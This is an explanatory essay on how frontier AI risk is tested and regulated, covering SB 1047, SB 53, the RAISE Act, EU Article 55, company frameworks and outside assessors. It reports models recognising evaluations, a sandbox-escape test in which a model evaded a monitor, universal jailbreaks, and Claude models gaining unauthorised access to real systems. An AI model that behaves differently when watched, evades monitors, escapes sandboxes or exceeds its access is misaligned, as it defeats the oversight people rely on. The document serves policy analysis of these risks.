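Developers look for dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks such as breaking into a practice network. A model that succeeds has the capability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. A later user may get the model to succeed.

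Tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend, can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000. A developer that runs 1,000 test tasks has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do something harmful about 100 times a day. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs about 3/p tests in a row without a failure. That means about 300,000 tests for a rate of one in 100,000, and three billion for a rate of one in a billion.

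This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model that considers this may still behave as it would anywhere else, but the tester cannot be sure, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently under test, but they had been programmed to do so.

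METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model in March. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic's Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.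 If the models' limited ability is the main reason for confidence, that confidence should shrink as models become more capable.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the risk that an earlier model could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

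### Watching the model instead

A developer that cannot prove a model safe in advance can try to stop harmful actions as they happen. Usually a second AI model reviews the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes out while planning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), states that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

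A monitor that reads a model's reasoning text can check only the work that the model writes down. Models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, but 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take about six minutes.

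AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs in this sandbox. The developer had switched off the safeguards in the version tested, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

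Safeguards against misuse have improved more. In December 2025 the British government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. But the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined. Several hours of work will discourage a casual user, but probably not a criminal group, which needs to succeed only once and can share the method.

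### SB 1047, the bill that asked for more

California's SB 1047 of 2024 came closer to requiring a result than any current law does. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

| Duty in the final bill | Type of clause |
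|---|---|
| Be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly | Performance standard |
| Take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm | Duty of effort |
| Do not release a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Requires a result, but sets no measure of it |
| Write and follow a safety protocol, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | Process standard |

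A developer can already meet the shutdown duty by stopping a model's training and turning off the servers that run it. Shutting down a copy that someone has stolen or downloaded is harder, but the final bill covered only copies under the developer's control.

Earlier drafts set a stricter duty of care, requiring developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. In August 2024 legislators changed this to reasonable care, which a developer could have shown without proving anything about the model. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similar models. The comparison would have counted against a company that was far more careless than its rivals, but weak tests might have passed as reasonable care if the whole industry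 relied on them.

The maximum fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. A developer that spent $1 billion on that computing power could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". The second objection has some merit against any law that requires safety without a way to measure it, but the bill's shutdown and audit duties did not depend on measuring safety.

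### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

1. Publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, decide which levels of capability are dangerous, reduce the risks and secure their models against theft.
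2. Follow that framework, and explain any significant change within 30 days.
3. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
5. Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

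These duties set a process standard, but a stricter one than the Massachusetts toxics law, which never required companies to carry out their plans. SB 53 makes a company's published promises legally binding, but the company writes them itself, so a vague framework gives the state little to enforce. The law does not require reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The word "reasonable" matters mainly in the ban on misleading statements, which exempts a company that was wrong in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the law's top category, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

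New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. The amended act drops the prohibition and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It goes further than California's law by giving developers only 72 hours to report an incident and by creating an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

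### Article 55 and its code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking them. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

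The duty to evaluate is a process standard that becomes stricter as methods improve. The duty to reduce risks is a duty to achieve a result, but the article sets no acceptable level of risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 leaves each company to set its own. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must define tiers of risk in advance, including for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It must leave a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

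The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The European Data Protection Board interprets the same phrase less strictly, as the most effective technology on the market. But researchers do not yet have a test that rules out misalignment, so a company can meet the code's standard and still not know whether its model is safe.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. As with the EU's code on marking AI content, a company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means.

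| | Does it require a result? | Who checks | What "reasonable" or "state of the art" adds | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Shutdown capability, and no release at "unreasonable risk" | Outside auditor and Attorney General | Compares a developer with its peers | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | No, but companies must follow their own frameworks | Attorney General | Protects some honest mistakes | $1 million per violation | In force |
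| RAISE Act, as amended | No, as in California | State financial regulator and Attorney General | Very little | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Article 55 | Companies must reduce systemic risk, but the law sets no level | European Commission's AI Office | Tests must keep up with the best methods | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

The AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by August 2027. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, so ignoring the European duty is much more expensive than ignoring the American ones.

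### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sought a more uniform national approach and discouraged state rules, according to GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling.

Several proposals would create federal duties. In July 2026, the law firm Haug Partners described a draft bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and carry out catastrophic risk plans before they deploy new models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write standards. Anthropic also sent Congress a draft bill, which leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought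 the bill would pre-empt so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. No such bill is known to have become law, so SB 53 still applies and New York's law is due to take effect in January.

### What the frameworks promise

The leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all identify dangerous levels of capability and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. They differ in which capabilities they track and how firmly they bind the company. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

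Anthropic has since loosened its policy too. Mowshowitz relays criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Calvin says the policy's third version abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally.

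SB 53 may have encouraged companies to split their safety promises between two documents. A company that can be fined for breaking promises in its legal framework has a reason to keep that framework modest and make its more ambitious promises elsewhere. The law requires the framework to cover internal use, but a company can describe its approach without committing itself to much.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to sacrifices the company has made for safety, including strict biological safeguards and its support for SB 53, which he says it wanted to be stronger. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because a company that promises to stop unless it can prove its model safe has to stop as long as no such proof exists. But if the company replaces that promise with its own judgement, outsiders will find it harder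 to hold the company to account.

Companies also decide when a model has crossed one of their thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published the review in November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

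### Incidents and enforcement so far

The best-documented incidents became public because companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

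Anthropic found three of the cases in July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A reporting deadline starts only when the company notices an incident, so by itself it can do little about one that takes seven months to discover.

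SB 53 might not have required Anthropic to report these cases. The law defines four types of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer because it was told the target was simulated fits none of these easily. METR's president told senators in September that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems have been observed to do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His testimony also covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

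No penalty under SB 53 or Article 55 is publicly known. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written. California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports the state has received.

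### Assessors inside the companies

METR piloted a wider form of outside assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Jurkovic and colleagues had earlier worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under an agreement that let the company block their review, though the company removed nothing from it.

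OpenAI followed in November, in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that the public learns much. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This worry is legitimate, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help rivals do the same. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement where they cannot check its reasoning.

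In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be trusted in this way. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. This is the most important objection, since bank supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to stay. METR has nonetheless published criticism that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, which suggests that its closeness to the company has not silenced it so far.

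### The American government's early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. It works like this:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".
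2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days' access. Trump withdrew that draft in May after raising concerns that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

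Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from the public until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and adds that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

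Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis for the left-leaning think tank, made the same case in October on the legal site Lawfare. He argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, as a licensing authority would. Companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, so a government request is hard to refuse. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also described the order as an involuntary licensing system.

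The government has forced two models off the market, which makes the system hard to call voluntary. But one use of export controls and one delayed launch do not prove that every future release will need approval, and outsiders cannot settle the question without the text of the framework.

Licensing would have a precedent, since American carmakers also need a certificate for every new model. But the exhaust limits were public and carmakers could contest the EPA's decisions in court, whereas an AI developer faces a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rule-making. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

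### Proof before release

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. On this view, the lack of a reliable test is a reason to keep the system off the market. The best argument for this requirement is that companies would spend far more on finding ways to show that a model is safe if they could not sell it without convincing evidence, much as the exhaust limits made carmakers invest in converters.

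The reply is that Congress could set a numerical limit on exhaust emissions because engineers could measure them and working catalysts already existed. Nobody can yet say what evidence would prove that a model is not misaligned. A regulator enforcing a law that required such proof would have to either ban new frontier models or accept weaker evidence as proof. Accepting weaker evidence would create the false sense of security that Newsom feared. Some supporters of such a law would accept a ban. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute and signed by Russell called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

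### Disclosure first

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting in its 2025 report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, based SB 53 largely on that advice. The Trahan and Obernolte draft takes a similar approach at the federal level. Supporters argue that legislators cannot write a good technical standard without knowing what companies do and what goes wrong. If Anthropic had not written its case down, METR could not have shown that it was inadequate. Disclosure also does little damage if the risks turn out to be smaller than people fear.

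Critics answer that legislatures may never tighten the rules, and that so far rules and commitments have mostly become weaker. New York weakened its bill before it took effect, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. Critics also argue that the penalties are too small to matter to companies of this size, and that companies control much of what they disclose. A legislature might tighten the rules after a serious incident, but these laws are meant to prevent the first one. Supporters could reduce the problem by writing stricter requirements into the law now, for example with a deadline for a regulator to set minimum tests.

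### Wait for better measurement

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes government approval of models and prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It warns that if approval can depend on guardrails against cyberattacks, another administration could make it depend on whether a model's answers agree with federal policy. A technical argument for waiting is that a legal test chosen too early may reward companies for passing it instead of making their models safer, especially if the models can recognise when they are being tested.

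In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to develop good practice with developers that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements on them. It also acknowledges that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks. If that continues, measurement may never improve quickly enough to justify a legal duty. Better measurement also requires access to unreleased models and internal records, and companies can refuse that access if testing is voluntary.

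The case for waiting is weaker for cyber risks than for misalignment. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the government's cyber benchmark could support a mandatory system, even though the order that created the benchmark rules out such a system. Testers can observe whether a model breaks into a practice network, although a failed attempt is weaker evidence of what it can do. Legislators could therefore require independent cyber tests now, with a published threshold for extra safeguards, while researchers look for a reliable test of misalignment.
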